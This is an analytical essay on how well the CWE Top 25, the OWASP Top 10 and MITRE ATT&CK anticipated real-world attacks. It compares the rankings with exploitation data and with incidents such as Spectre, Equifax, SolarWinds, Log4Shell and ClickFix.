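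The Top 25 did slightly better than the persistence forecast on newcomers. Three classes entered the exploited ranking in 2025: authentication bypass using an alternate path, heap-based buffer overflow and cross-site scripting. The persistence forecast misses all three by definition, while the first ten classes of the 2024 Top 25 included cross-site scripting. This was not a bold prediction, because cross-site scripting was already first in that list. VulnCheck had named the other two newcomers among the classes that the 2024 Top 25 left out. Heap-based buffer overflow was new partly because MITRE had changed its counting rules and had not previously ranked it separately.

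This comparison covers only one pair of years, and neither forecast was available in June 2024, when the 2025 data start. The 2024 Top 25 came out that November, and MITRE took the data for its 2024 exploited ranking from KEV at the end of January 2025. Exploitation also shifts from year to year. Type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, ranked second among exploited weaknesses in 2024, though only 39th in the general ranking, and was not among the ten most exploited in 2025. Still, a record of the previous year's attacks would have helped a defender predict what attackers would use better than the highest-ranked weaknesses in the Top 25.

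### A NIST estimate of exploitation

Mell and his colleagues estimated how likely attackers were to exploit each of 130 common weakness classes. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between this probability and the number of CVE records in the class, which seems to contradict the weak correlation in the 2025 table.

They had no direct count of attacks, so they used the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS is a machine learning service that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. For a weakness class *w* on date *d*, Mell and colleagues combined the EPSS scores of all the vulnerabilities *v* in the class:

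P(*w*, *d*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − EPSS(*v*, *d*))

The product is the probability that attackers exploit none of the vulnerabilities, so P is the probability that they exploit at least one. If a class has three vulnerabilities with scores of 10%, 5% and 2%, the probability that attackers exploit none of them is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. P is therefore about 16%.

Mell and his colleagues calculated P every week from April 2021 to March 2024 and sorted the classes into groups:

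- For 10 classes (8%), P was 1.00 throughout. These included cross-site scripting, OS command injection and out-of-bounds write.
- For 56 classes (43%), it stayed between 0.90 and 1.00.
- For the remaining 64 (49%), it was lower. One of these, improper restriction of power consumption, never rose above 0.10.

They describe the last group as weaknesses that attackers exploit less than 90% of the time, and conclude that for long periods attackers use no vulnerability of these types. That conclusion is too strong, because P is the probability for a single 30-day window, and a class with a P of 0.85 will probably be exploited in that window. One member of the group, a type of race condition in which data change between being checked and being used, had an average P of 0.70. The study shows only that exploitation was less certain for about half the classes.

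The formula also treats vulnerabilities as independent. If attackers tend to exploit several related flaws in the same campaign, it will overstate the chance that at least one flaw in a class is exploited. EPSS may also miss attacks that are visible only on the victim's computer, because it is trained mainly on data from network-traffic sensors.

Much of the 0.90 correlation is built into the formula, because each additional vulnerability can only raise P. A class with 300 vulnerabilities that each have a 1% chance of exploitation has a P of 95%, and a class with 3,000 of them has a P of practically 100%, even if attackers have no special interest in either. Mell and his colleagues found that P rose steeply up to about 300 CVE records and was then almost flat up to more than 23,000. They warn against using the number of records in place of P. For example, improper checks for dropped privileges,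 with 19 records, had a higher average P than improper validation of integrity checks, with 97.

The 130 classes also range in size from 3 records to 25,177, and the Top 25 contains only classes near the upper end. Of the 22 classes in the 2025 list that the study included, 21 had a P of at least 0.90 throughout. P is of little use for ranking classes with nearly the same value.

The KEV figures count how many vulnerabilities attackers used, while P reflects only whether they used at least one. The KEV figures also cover only flaws disclosed in one year, whereas P includes older ones. OS command injection had 20 KEV entries in the 2025 table and exposure of sensitive information had one, but both had a P of 1.00 throughout the NIST study.

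The two correlations are therefore compatible. Attackers are more likely to use some flaw from a very common class than from a very rare one, so the number of records is a sensible way to pick a few dozen classes from more than 900. However, it is a poor way to decide which of those classes to fix first.

### Repeated entries and changed mapping rules

The Top 25 changes little from year to year. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) identifies 15 weaknesses that were in every edition from 2019 to 2023. Copying the 2019 list would therefore have correctly predicted at least 15 of the 25 entries in 2023. Eleven of the 15 were still on the list in 2025.

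MITRE calls these 15 the most challenging weaknesses today, since developers keep making the mistakes despite years of publicity. But a ranking shows only how common each mistake is compared with the others. If programmers made every kind of mistake half as often, the list would stay the same. More records would not prove that programmers had become more careless either, because there is more software each year and more people search it for flaws.

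If the list has any foresight, it should be in the classes that move. MITRE's *Trends in Real-World CWEs* (2023) picks out three that had risen every year since 2019, and recommends that developers consider giving them priority:

- Missing authorization rose from 36th in 2019 to 11th in 2023, and was 4th by 2025.
- Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places it shouldn't, rose from 32nd to 19th but slipped to 22nd by 2025.
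- Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, such as changing the account number in a web address to see someone else's account, rose from below 40th to 38th, and was 24th by 2025.

None of the three had a KEV entry in the 2025 table. MITRE's point about detection applies to the two authorization classes, so attackers may be using them more than KEV shows. But so far, known attacks don't support the ranking's clearest warnings.

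Other changes in rank reflect how analysts classify vulnerabilities. Untrusted search path, a weakness in how a program looks for the files it needs, fell from 22nd in 2019 to below 40th in 2021. A close relative, uncontrolled search path element, rose to 27th by 2023. MITRE thinks this probably happened because analysts had become more careful about telling the two apart. The fall of untrusted search path was therefore not a sign of progress.

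Improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer (CWE-119) fell from 1st in the 2019 Top 25 to 17th in 2023. MITRE called this a small but encouraging development and suggested that growing attention to memory safety might explain it. But some of the fall may have occurred only because analysts moved from this broad class to out-of-bounds write, a more specific error of the same kind, which ranked 1st in 2023.

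In 2025 MITRE stopped mapping specific weaknesses to broader ones in its simplified set of 130. Before then, it did not count a class that had no broader equivalent in the set.

Six classes were new to the 2025 list, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025). Four of them (improper access control and three types of buffer overflow) had no earlier rank because of the old rules. The other two rose only slightly, with authorization bypass through a user-controlled key moving from 30th to 24th and allocation of resources without limits from 26th to 25th. Neither of these two had any KEV entries.

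Most of the six departures may also result from the new rules. Improper privilege management (CWE-269) kept 219 of the 633 records it would have had under the old rules. The rest were counted under more specific classes, including 88 under execution with unnecessary privileges. MITRE makes an exception for integer overflow, whose departure it does not attribute to the change.

The classifications are also uncertain. MITRE flagged those of 9,468 of the 39,080 records in the 2025 dataset as possibly too vague or wrong, and asked the organisations that published the records to check them. It received answers about 2,459. MITRE's staff reviewed some of the rest, and for the first time a language model suggested more specific classes. The organisation with the most records had often listed a broad class alongside the correct specific one, so a single flaw counted towards both. MITRE removed the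 duplicates and found that they had considerably affected the results.

A more specific list is probably more useful to programmers, because "heap-based buffer overflow" gives them a better idea of what to fix than "improper restriction of operations within the bounds of a memory buffer". But it also makes years harder to compare. To find out whether a weakness had really become more common, MITRE would have to apply the old and new rules to the same data for several years and publish both rankings.

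### The expert list of 2009

The first Top 25 can be compared with the longest record of later attacks. About 40 software security experts contributed to MITRE's *2009 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Programming Errors* (2009), a joint project with the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They estimated how common each weakness was because suitable statistics weren't readily available. They did not rank the 25 entries, so we can test the list only on which weaknesses it included.

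In an email to CWE's board, board member Joe Jarzombek (2025) compared the 2009 and 2025 lists and found five weaknesses in both. He attributed 36 KEV entries to four of them, but the figures in the email add up to 33: 20 for OS command injection, 7 for cross-site scripting, 4 for SQL injection and 2 for improper input validation. The fifth, cross-site request forgery, had none.

The email also left out a sixth repeated class, code injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of the program's code. Code injection is in both lists and had seven KEV entries in 2025, which brings the total for the six repeated classes to 40 of the 123 entries.

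That total depends on how strictly we match the classes. The 2009 experts listed memory errors under the broad CWE-119, while the 2025 list has separate entries for out-of-bounds writes, out-of-bounds reads and three types of buffer overflow. Counting those five as successes for the experts adds 25 KEV entries and brings the total to 65, more than half. This is fair in that the 2009 list did include these errors, but it credits the experts for a class that covers almost any failure to stay within the bounds of a block of memory.

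The experts did better than chance. CWE had more than 700 other entries in 2009, and 25 picked at random would have produced about one exact match with the 2025 list on average. But most of the six repeated classes were already familiar problems. The persistence forecast would also have predicted their return, so the experts needed no special insight into the attacks of the 2020s to choose them.

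A year later, MITRE and SANS replaced many of the broad classes with narrower ones that programmers could act on more easily. MITRE's *2010 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2010) ranked the entries with the help of ratings from more than 20 organisations. Nine of its classes are in the 2025 list and account for 56 KEV entries, so the narrower list did better than the 2009 one on exact matches.

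The top of the list hardly changed between 2010 and 2025. In 2010 cross-site scripting ranked first, SQL injection second, the classic buffer overflow third and cross-site request forgery fourth. In 2025 cross-site scripting and SQL injection were again first and second, and cross-site request forgery was third. The 2010 list came from expert judgement and the 2025 list from tens of thousands of records, but in both, cross-site request forgery ranked high and missing authentication, 19th in 2010, ranked low.

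Neither the 2009 nor the 2010 list names use after free or deserialization of untrusted data, which together had 25 KEV entries in the 2025 table. Omitting these weaknesses was more serious than ranking them wrongly, because a company that budgeted from either list would have had no prompt to look for them.

Jarzombek asked at what point it becomes negligent to release software with weaknesses that have been on the list for 16 years. The question is strongest for SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent, and much weaker for a class as broad as improper input validation. He also asked why the list includes seven classes with no KEV entries.

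### Spectre and Meltdown

The CWE catalogue was compiled from software flaws and was poorly suited to flaws in processors. On 3 January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit a time-saving technique in modern processors. When a program reaches a decision, the processor predicts the outcome and continues before the outcome has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but this temporary work, called transient execution, can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.

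MITRE's *CWE-1420* includes an example of the first Spectre variant. A program checks that a requested position is within a list, reads the item there, and uses that item to choose a location in a second list. The attacker requests a position far outside the first list. The processor wrongly predicts that the request will pass the check, so it reads the secret stored there and fetches the matching location in the second list. It cancels the work when it detects the mistake, but the fetched location stays in the cache. The attacker can then work out the secret by measuring which location is quickest to read.

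MITRE released *CWE-1037* on 29 March 2018, 12 weeks after researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. The entry covers processor optimisations that remove or modify security-critical code, and gives both attacks as examples. People often overlook it when they describe the catalogue's response as slow, with hardware entries only in 2020 and entries for transient execution only in 2024, though both of those dates are right.

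MITRE extended the catalogue to hardware in general with version 4.0, dated 24 February 2020. US-CERT's *New CWE List of Common Security Weaknesses* (2020), a US government notice, confirms that earlier versions had described software weaknesses. MITRE added 20 more hardware entries that December. It added another entry on traces left by transient execution in 2021, according to CVELogic's *CWE-1342*, a page in a vulnerability database.

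Constable, the Intel researcher who submitted the later entries, explains that none of these entries fully described even the first Spectre variant. The 2018 entry described the processor as bypassing a security check, but the attack also works on decisions unrelated to security. A second entry covered only hardware that handles errors and security checks. A third applied only when the attacker and victim shared hardware, although researchers had carried out a version of the attack over a network. The 2021 entry implied that processors should clear away the traces, which is often impractical.

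Intel proposed a single new entry at the end of 2021. In September 2022 MITRE asked for several entries that could replace some of the old ones, so Intel, AMD, Arm and two security companies had to agree on what the various attacks had in common. MITRE released the resulting four entries on 29 February 2024, a little over six years after the attacks became public. The catalogue therefore had an entry that mentioned the attacks after 12 weeks, a general set of hardware classes after two years, and classes that described the weakness well after six years.

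During those years, companies had to describe their flaws in terms that didn't fit. When Intel disclosed a transient execution flaw in 2021, its public description used the wording of a general class for systems whose responses reveal information. It mentioned an "observable response discrepancy" in some Intel processors but did not indicate the cause. With the 2024 wording, Constable could explain that the processor briefly carries out incorrect operations when a program modifies its own code.

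However, defenders acted before the 2024 entry was written. The entry cites Intel's guidance on protecting programs that run other people's code, such as web browsers. Intel published that guidance on 3 January 2018, the day the attacks were made public.

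## The OWASP Top 10 for web applications: entries chosen by data and by survey

Rankings based on past data are slow to include new kinds of mistake. Since 2017 OWASP has partly corrected for this in its web Top 10 by taking only eight of the ten entries from test results. Practitioners choose the other two in a survey meant to cover risks that the test results don't yet show. The survey entries are therefore a natural test of whether experts can anticipate attacks.

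### How OWASP fills the ten places

The survey came out of a dispute over a draft that OWASP published early in 2017, which had two new headings that many readers disliked. Slides from a talk in Cambridge by OWASP (2018) record the complaint that one of them, underprotected APIs, amounted to "failure to buy a tool" and came from a vendor with an interest in selling it. The project's leaders stood down, and their successors needed two replacement headings. In August OWASP (2017) announced that it would choose them through an industry survey.

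The survey drew 516 responses by 18 September. Respondents ranked four weaknesses from candidates that had narrowly missed the list or come up in feedback on the draft. According to the finished edition, OWASP (2017), exposure of private information ranked first, followed by cryptographic failures, deserialization of untrusted data, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, and insufficient logging and monitoring. Existing headings covered three of these, so OWASP added only deserialization and logging.

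OWASP had little test data on authorization bypass, so it was pleased to see such flaws do well in the survey. Four years later, broken access control, the category that includes them, rose from fifth to first, and this time OWASP (2024) reported more occurrences of it in tested applications than of any other category. The voters had noticed a problem that testers measured later, though access control was already a well-known concern in 2017.

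To order the 2017 list, OWASP rated each heading from 1 to 3 on four factors:

risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) / 3 × impact

The prevalence ratings came from test data on about 114,000 applications. Andrew van der Stock, the new project leader, called the other ratings "our best judgement" (OWASP, 2017). The formula leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt the attack, which a forecast of attacks would need most. Later editions take exploitability and impact from the CVSS scores of disclosed flaws, which also omit this likelihood.

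The survey has filled six places in three editions with only four subjects:

| Survey entry | Survey result | Rank when listed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure deserialization | 3rd in 2017 | 8th | Merged into Software and Data Integrity Failures in 2021 |
| Insufficient logging and monitoring | 5th in 2017, 3rd in 2021, chosen again in 2025 | 10th, then 9th twice | Renamed in 2021 and 2025 |
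| Server-side request forgery | 1st in 2021 | 10th | Merged into Broken Access Control in 2025 |
| Software supply chain failures | First choice of half the voters in 2025 | 3rd | Expanded from an older heading on outdated components |

### Insecure deserialization

Programs often turn an object in memory, such as a user's profile, into a string they can store or send, and rebuild the object later. If an attacker can change the string, the program may rebuild something harmful. In one of OWASP's examples, a forum keeps each user's role in a cookie, and an attacker edits the cookie to become an administrator. In the worst cases, the rebuilt object runs the attacker's commands.

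In *Top 10-2017 A8-Insecure Deserialization* (2017), OWASP acknowledges that the entry is based on a survey and "not on quantifiable data". The voters had recent research to go on. Hoelscher (2018) explains in *2017 OWASP A8 Update* that many people had thought the Java version of the flaw too hard to exploit until 2015, when the company Foxglove Security demonstrated attacks on WebLogic, Jenkins and other popular software. On 5 September 2017, while the survey was still open, the makers of Struts, a framework for Java web applications, announced a deserialization flaw that attackers were using within days.

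The entry therefore came after the first attacks but before most of the damage. Criminals broke into many WebLogic servers from late 2017, and in July 2025 attackers used a deserialization flaw to break into Microsoft SharePoint servers at hundreds of organisations. The weakness also had 11 KEV entries in MITRE's 2025 table. A programmer who read the entry in 2017 and stopped accepting serialized objects from untrusted sources, as OWASP advised, would have been well prepared.

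The ranking was less successful. OWASP gave deserialization the lowest rating for exploitability because ready-made attacks rarely worked without changes, and it scored (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 × 3 = 5. With the highest rating it would have scored 7, level with the entries in second to fourth place. One of those, added in 2017 based on test data, was XML external entities, a flaw that makes XML software fetch outside files. Deserialization, the new technical flaw chosen by voters, has held up better. It was in MITRE's 2025 Top 25 and XML external entities was not, but OWASP had ranked deserialization four places lower.

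### Insufficient logging and monitoring

An application with poor logging keeps no useful record of events such as failed logins, or keeps one that nobody looks at. Attackers can stay in the system unnoticed for months. Van der Stock noted that many people see poor logging as a missing control rather than a weakness. It is also awkward to test for, so OWASP suggested that testers ask the organisation afterwards whether it had noticed their attacks.

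There were many earlier cases. From May to July 2017, attackers were in the systems of Equifax, a US credit agency, and stole the records of about 147 million people. An expired certificate had stopped a monitoring device from inspecting the encrypted traffic they used. Equifax announced the breach on 7 September, so some survey respondents probably had it in mind when they voted.

Later cases are just as easy to find, but they earn the entry little credit as a forecast because almost any long intrusion involves a failure to notice it. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021) describes a children's health plan whose breach may have lasted more than seven years, but such cases were already predictable in 2017. The entry's advice is still sound.

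The category's name has changed more than the idea behind it. In 2025 OWASP replaced "monitoring" with "alerting" in the heading because logs are of little value if nobody acts on them. The US retailer Target had shown this in 2013, when its security staff received alerts about an intrusion and did not follow them up.

Keeping logging on the list has also taken up one of the two survey places in every edition, leaving only one for anything newer in 2021 and again in 2025.

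### Server-side request forgery

Many web applications fetch a page from an address that a user supplies, for example to show a preview. In server-side request forgery, the attacker supplies an address inside the organisation's network. The firewall lets the request through because it comes from a trusted server. Cloud computing made the attack more dangerous, since most cloud providers run an internal service that can give a server its access credentials on request.

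In March 2019 an attacker made a misconfigured firewall at Capital One, a US bank, request credentials for the bank's cloud storage from that service, and obtained data on about 106 million people. From January 2021 other attackers used a request forgery flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, to get past the login and read mail. They broke into tens of thousands of organisations after Microsoft published a fix in March.

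OWASP gave server-side request forgery its own heading on 24 September 2021, two and a half years after the Capital One theft. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) lists the theft of cloud credentials among its example attacks, but such a theft had already happened. The 2017 edition deserves a little credit because its last pages name the flaw among eight additional risks to consider, 16 months before the Capital One attack. But OWASP listed those risks by CWE number, with no ranking or advice, so readers would have had little reason to pick that one out.

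van der Stock, Glas and colleagues (2021) credit the 2021 entry to Orange Tsai, a security researcher who had reported the Exchange flaw to Microsoft. The deserialization entry had a similar origin. OWASP thanks Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence for help with writing it, and they had presented the Java attack at an OWASP conference in 2015. Both entries passed on what researchers already knew, and passed it on sooner than the test data would have. In 2021 testers found server-side request forgery in only 2.72% of the applications they tested for it.

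OWASP listed the flaw after the two best-known attacks that used it. The entry was still useful because attackers kept using the flaw, against Exchange again in 2022 and against Ivanti's remote-access products in early 2024.

The 2025 merger of server-side request forgery into Broken Access Control was no surprise. DevClass, a news site for developers, had remarked in its report on the 2021 list that the flaw seemed more like a vulnerability than a category, and OWASP had hoped from the start to fold it into a larger heading. However, the remedy for server-side request forgery is mainly to limit which addresses a server may contact, and a programmer told to fix "broken access control" will more likely check what each user is allowed to do. Van der Stock argued similarly in 2017 that cross-site scripting should stay separate from injection because the two need different fixes. He promised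 to defend the separation until cross-site scripting had nearly disappeared, but OWASP merged them in the next edition.

### Outdated components and malicious updates

The supply chain category in the 2025 list grew out of one added in 2013, Using Components with Known Vulnerabilities. Programmers build applications largely from other people's code, and a flaw in a component becomes a flaw in every application that includes it. Each application stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix.

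The Equifax breach closely matched a risk OWASP had warned of four years earlier, the use of components with known flaws. The attackers got in through a flaw in Struts in May 2017, two months after a fix became available. (Some early reports wrongly blamed a deserialization flaw disclosed that September.) OWASP had told organisations what to do about the risk but ranked it ninth. It kept that ranking in the edition published two months after Equifax announced the breach, which cites the Struts flaw as the cause of "significant breaches".

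Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, tested the heading again in December 2021. Log4j is a component that Java programs use to write their logs. If a program logged text containing a certain kind of lookup command, Log4j would contact the address in the command and could load the attacker's code from it. Attackers could often trigger this by typing the command into a login form or chat window.

OWASP released its new edition 11 weeks before Log4Shell was disclosed, and the vulnerability fits at least four of its headings: it is a form of injection, it involves deserialization, it was in a third-party component, and the page on logging warned of attacks on logging systems through badly encoded log data. Few engineers would have found the Log4j flaw by following any of these entries. OWASP's *A06:2021* (2021) was more useful for its advice that organisations keep an inventory of all their components,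 including those components' own dependencies. Organisations that had one could find their copies of Log4j much faster.

An inventory is less help when the update itself is malicious. In 2020 attackers put a hidden back door into updates for Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. OWASP's *A08:2021* (2021) reports that the update went to more than 18,000 organisations and that the attackers affected around 100 of them. The page introduced a new heading, Software and Data Integrity Failures, nine months after the attack was discovered. The delay is longer if counted from June 2017, when the destructive NotPetya program spread through hijacked updates for Ukrainian accounting software. The 2017 edition has no heading for hijacked updates. Its closest entry is third-party content, which it lists as an additional risk.

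The page recommends digital signatures first. The attackers added malicious code to SolarWinds' update before the company signed it, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. The page's later advice to protect the systems that build software comes closer to addressing what failed.

In 2025, half of the voters ranked supply chain failures first, according to SC Media. OWASP published the new heading in a draft edition, which MITRE dates to 6 November 2025. Seven weeks earlier, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud had begun to infect npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. A second, larger wave followed in late November.

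The published entry came between the two waves. The survey's voters may have chosen it before either wave, since OWASP had planned to hold the survey early in 2025. But they already had SolarWinds and several years of malicious packages to learn from, and the entry came years after this class of attack first appeared.

OWASP has little test data for the heading. Socket (2025), a company that sells protection against malicious packages, notes that the heading had the highest average incidence of any, 5.19%, although OWASP could link only 11 CVE records to it. OWASP reports that it also had the fewest occurrences. Both can be true if testers checked few applications for these problems but often found them. In 2021 no CVE records matched the components heading, so its sixth place that year rested partly on a default value of 5 that OWASP used for its exploitability and impact.

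### A taxonomy of open-source supply chain attacks

The category of supply chain failures is too broad to show a defender where an attacker might get in. In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) tried to list every way. They collected attacks from 183 academic works and from incident reports, and arranged them as an attack tree. The root is the attacker's goal of getting malicious code into an open-source project so that its users run it, and each branch divides into more specific ways of achieving that goal. They expanded an earlier tree from 19 attack vectors to 107 and linked it to 94 real incidents and 33 safeguards.

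Seventeen supply chain security specialists reviewed the tree, and Ladisa and colleagues changed some names and positions in response. They also surveyed 134 software developers. The reviews support the claim that the tree was clear and fairly complete in 2022, but they can't show that it would cover later attacks, because the reviewers knew the same incidents as the designers.

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, is a harder test. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending helpful contributions in 2021, and other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions with a back door that could have given its owner control of many servers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

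Ladisa and colleagues had described the conditions for this attack quite well. They wrote that anonymous contributors gain trust through good work and may become maintainers, and that short-handed projects are more open to social engineering. But their model excluded insiders and assumed an attacker with no special access to the project. Jia Tan fit that assumption in 2021 but had gained special access by 2024, when the back door went in.

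The taxonomy therefore partly anticipated the attack. It would have led a careful reader to worry about how strangers gain trust, but its scope excluded the last stage, in which a trusted maintainer releases bad code. Taxonomies often exclude insiders to keep the list of threats manageable, but this is risky for open-source projects because an outsider can become an insider just by doing useful work for long enough.

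### Awareness and simple flaws

If OWASP's warnings work, programmers should make fewer of the mistakes it lists. In *Have things changed now?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2012) looked for signs of this in a decade of reports on SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They expected reports to rise as the flaws became known and then fall as programmers learned to prevent them. Reports rose steeply from 2004 to 2006 and then stayed high, with about as many in 2009 as in 2006.

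The share of complex attacks did not grow over time, which is evidence against one innocent explanation, that programmers had fixed the easy flaws and researchers were now finding difficult ones. Scholte and colleagues examined 2,632 vulnerabilities whose reports included the text that an attacker would send. They classed an attack as complex if it contained tricks for getting past a filter, such as unusual encodings. The great majority were simple, so most of the programs apparently had no filter to get past.

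These examples are an imperfect measure because researchers wrote them to prove that a flaw existed and had no reason to add unnecessary tricks. They were also available for only about a quarter of the reports on the two flaws. Other results are more encouraging. SQL injection reports shifted from popular applications to less popular ones, which suggests that the larger projects had improved. In the ten most affected open-source applications, flaws were reported an average of 4.33 years after a program's first release, so some of them probably dated from before their programmers had heard the warnings.

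Scholte and colleagues concluded that awareness programmes had not been enough, and called for languages and platforms that prevent these mistakes by design. The history of cross-site request forgery supports this conclusion. Van der Stock added it to the Top 10 in 2007 as a forward-looking entry, without any data and ten years before the survey existed. He estimated then that nearly every application had the flaw. By 2017 testers found it in about 5% of applications, and OWASP dropped it from the list.

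Van der Stock called this a huge success for the Top 10. The starting figure is only an estimate, and few known attacks have used the flaw, so the warning may have prevented less harm than the fall suggests. Van der Stock also named a more direct cause. Modern web frameworks protect against the flaw "without doing anything" on the programmer's part. The list may have encouraged the makers of those frameworks to add this protection, but nobody has shown how much.

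Cross-site scripting was just as well publicized, but fewer frameworks prevented it automatically. The 2017 edition reports that testers still found it in about two-thirds of all applications.

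## MITRE ATT&CK: how soon attack techniques were listed

CWE and the OWASP Top 10 classify mistakes in software, but attackers often get in without exploiting one, for example by persuading an employee to approve a login. ATT&CK classifies what attackers do, so it covers these attacks too.

MITRE built the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known hacking groups and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what such groups do. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the public version of May 2015 had 96 techniques, all for Windows networks. Version 20, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), came out on 13 October 2026 with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems.

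### Tactics, techniques and evidence of use

A tactic is an attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a way to reach that goal, such as copying stored passwords from a computer, and a sub-technique is a more specific way, such as copying them from one part of Windows.

MITRE gives a behaviour its own entry if defenders would have to detect or prevent it differently from those already listed. Strom and colleagues give two examples. Process injection, in which attackers hide their code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and it differs enough from related methods. SQL injection has no entry of its own because its variants call for much the same detection and fixes.

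ATT&CK has a reputation for including only what attackers have been seen to do. The actual rule is looser, and accepts four kinds of evidence:

- public reports of real attacks
- private reports, if the technique itself is publicly known
- circumstantial evidence that attackers are using a technique that few victims report
- published research on a technique that no attacker is known to have used

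For the last kind, MITRE judges how useful the technique would be to attackers and how likely they are to adopt it, which makes the entry in effect a forecast. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* justifies the practice by noting that new techniques "often get used in the wild quickly". But MITRE doesn't label the entries that began this way, so it is hard to check how many of these forecasts came true.

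MITRE adds most techniques to ATT&CK after attackers have used them, and it doesn't claim to predict new attacks. The fair tests are therefore how long MITRE took to list a technique and whether attackers kept using it afterwards.

### Lag for five techniques

Each ATT&CK page has a creation date, but readers see a new entry only when MITRE releases the next version, so the dates below come mainly from MITRE's *Version History*. New versions now appear every April and October, so even an entry that MITRE wrote immediately would wait three months on average to be published. This section measures lags from May 2015 at the earliest, when ATT&CK became public.

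| Technique | Early use | Lag counted from | Listed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data for ransom | AIDS Trojan, 1989 | May 2015 | 30 April 2019 | 3 years 11 months |
| Supply chain compromise | SK Communications, 2011 | May 2015 | April 2018 | 2 years 11 months |
| Voice phishing | Long before 2015 | May 2015 | 31 October 2023 | 8 years 5 months |
| Repeated login approval requests | Reported in December 2021 | December 2021 | 25 April 2022 | Under 5 months |
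| Copy-and-paste deception (ClickFix) | March 2024 | March 2024 | 22 April 2025 | Almost 14 months |

Ransomware was already a serious criminal business when ATT&CK became public. CryptoLocker had spread widely in 2013, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals and companies around the world in May 2017. MITRE added the technique *Data Encrypted for Impact* in 2019, almost two years after WannaCry, together with a new tactic called Impact. Until then, an analyst could use ATT&CK to record how WannaCry spread but not that it encrypted the victims' files.

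Strom and colleagues explain that the earlier tactics were mostly based on the assumption that attackers wanted to steal information. MITRE knew about ransomware, since it created an entry for it, *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2017), in its catalogue for mobile devices 17 months before it created one for company networks.

MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) preceded the discovery of the SolarWinds attack by more than two and a half years. MITRE created a narrower entry for software in March 2020, according to Y-Security's copy of the page, *T1195.002 Compromise Software Supply Chain*. But such attacks predate both entries. The narrower entry, also titled *Supply Chain Compromise*, cites a 2011 attack on SK Communications, a South Korean internet company, and the 2017 attack on CCleaner, a popular clean-up tool, among other cases.

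The supply chain entry might also have been of little help to SolarWinds' customers. The page's current detection advice begins with software that comes from unusual sources or has a mismatched signature, and the SolarWinds update had neither problem. Its suggestion to watch for connections to new destinations is more relevant, because the back door contacted a server the attackers controlled.

ATT&CK did best on repeated login approval requests. Many companies ask employees to confirm each login on their phones. An attacker who has stolen a password can keep trying to log in until the employee, tired of the messages, accepts one. The security company Mandiant reported in December 2021 that suspected Russian hackers were doing this, and MITRE listed the technique in the next ATT&CK release as *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* (2022). Five months later, an attacker got into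 Uber's systems after a contractor accepted one of many such requests. MITRE's entry also recommends specific defenses, such as limiting the number of requests and having users enter a code from the login screen.

In a ClickFix attack, a web page asks visitors to prove they are human by pressing a series of keys, which paste a harmful command into Windows and run it. Proofpoint, another security company, first saw the method in March 2024. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 14 March 2025 that it had "gone mainstream", more than five weeks before MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) became public.

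The lag for ClickFix would be zero if we counted its parent technique, User Execution, which since 2018 has covered attacks that trick people into running something. But the older sub-techniques concerned harmful links and files, and MITRE points out that pasting in a command may bypass the email filters and browser protections meant for those. A defender who relied on the older sub-techniques would probably have strengthened the wrong defences.

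Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, had the longest lag. In July 2020 attackers phoned Twitter employees and used the access they gained to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. MITRE added voice phishing to ATT&CK more than three years later, as a result of what its *Updates* (2023) calls "a minor scoping change".

The three long lags all involve attacks outside ATT&CK's original scope. ATT&CK began as a list of what attackers do after breaking into a network, and MITRE didn't add a tactic for the break-in itself until April 2018. The two newer techniques fit the existing scope, and MITRE listed them much sooner. Five well-known cases can't establish a typical lag, but they suggest that scope decisions delay new listings more than slow editing does.

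### How often listed techniques recur

A late entry is still useful if attackers keep using the technique. The best evidence for this comes from the Sightings project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Companies including Fortinet, JP Morgan Chase and Verizon contribute anonymous records of techniques they have detected. Fifteen techniques made up about 90% of the more than a million sightings in the project's first round, from April 2019 to July 2021. ATT&CK had well over 150 techniques at the time, so a defender could have started with fewer than a tenth of them.

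However, sightings also depend on what security products can detect, and one active piece of malware can produce thousands. A common technique isn't necessarily dangerous. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that attackers use to learn about a network and administrators routinely use to fix connections.

There is less evidence on stability from year to year. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common techniques and their frequency changed little between the two halves of the year. The most common technique was developing capabilities, mostly malware, and 69% of the accounts had used Claude for it.

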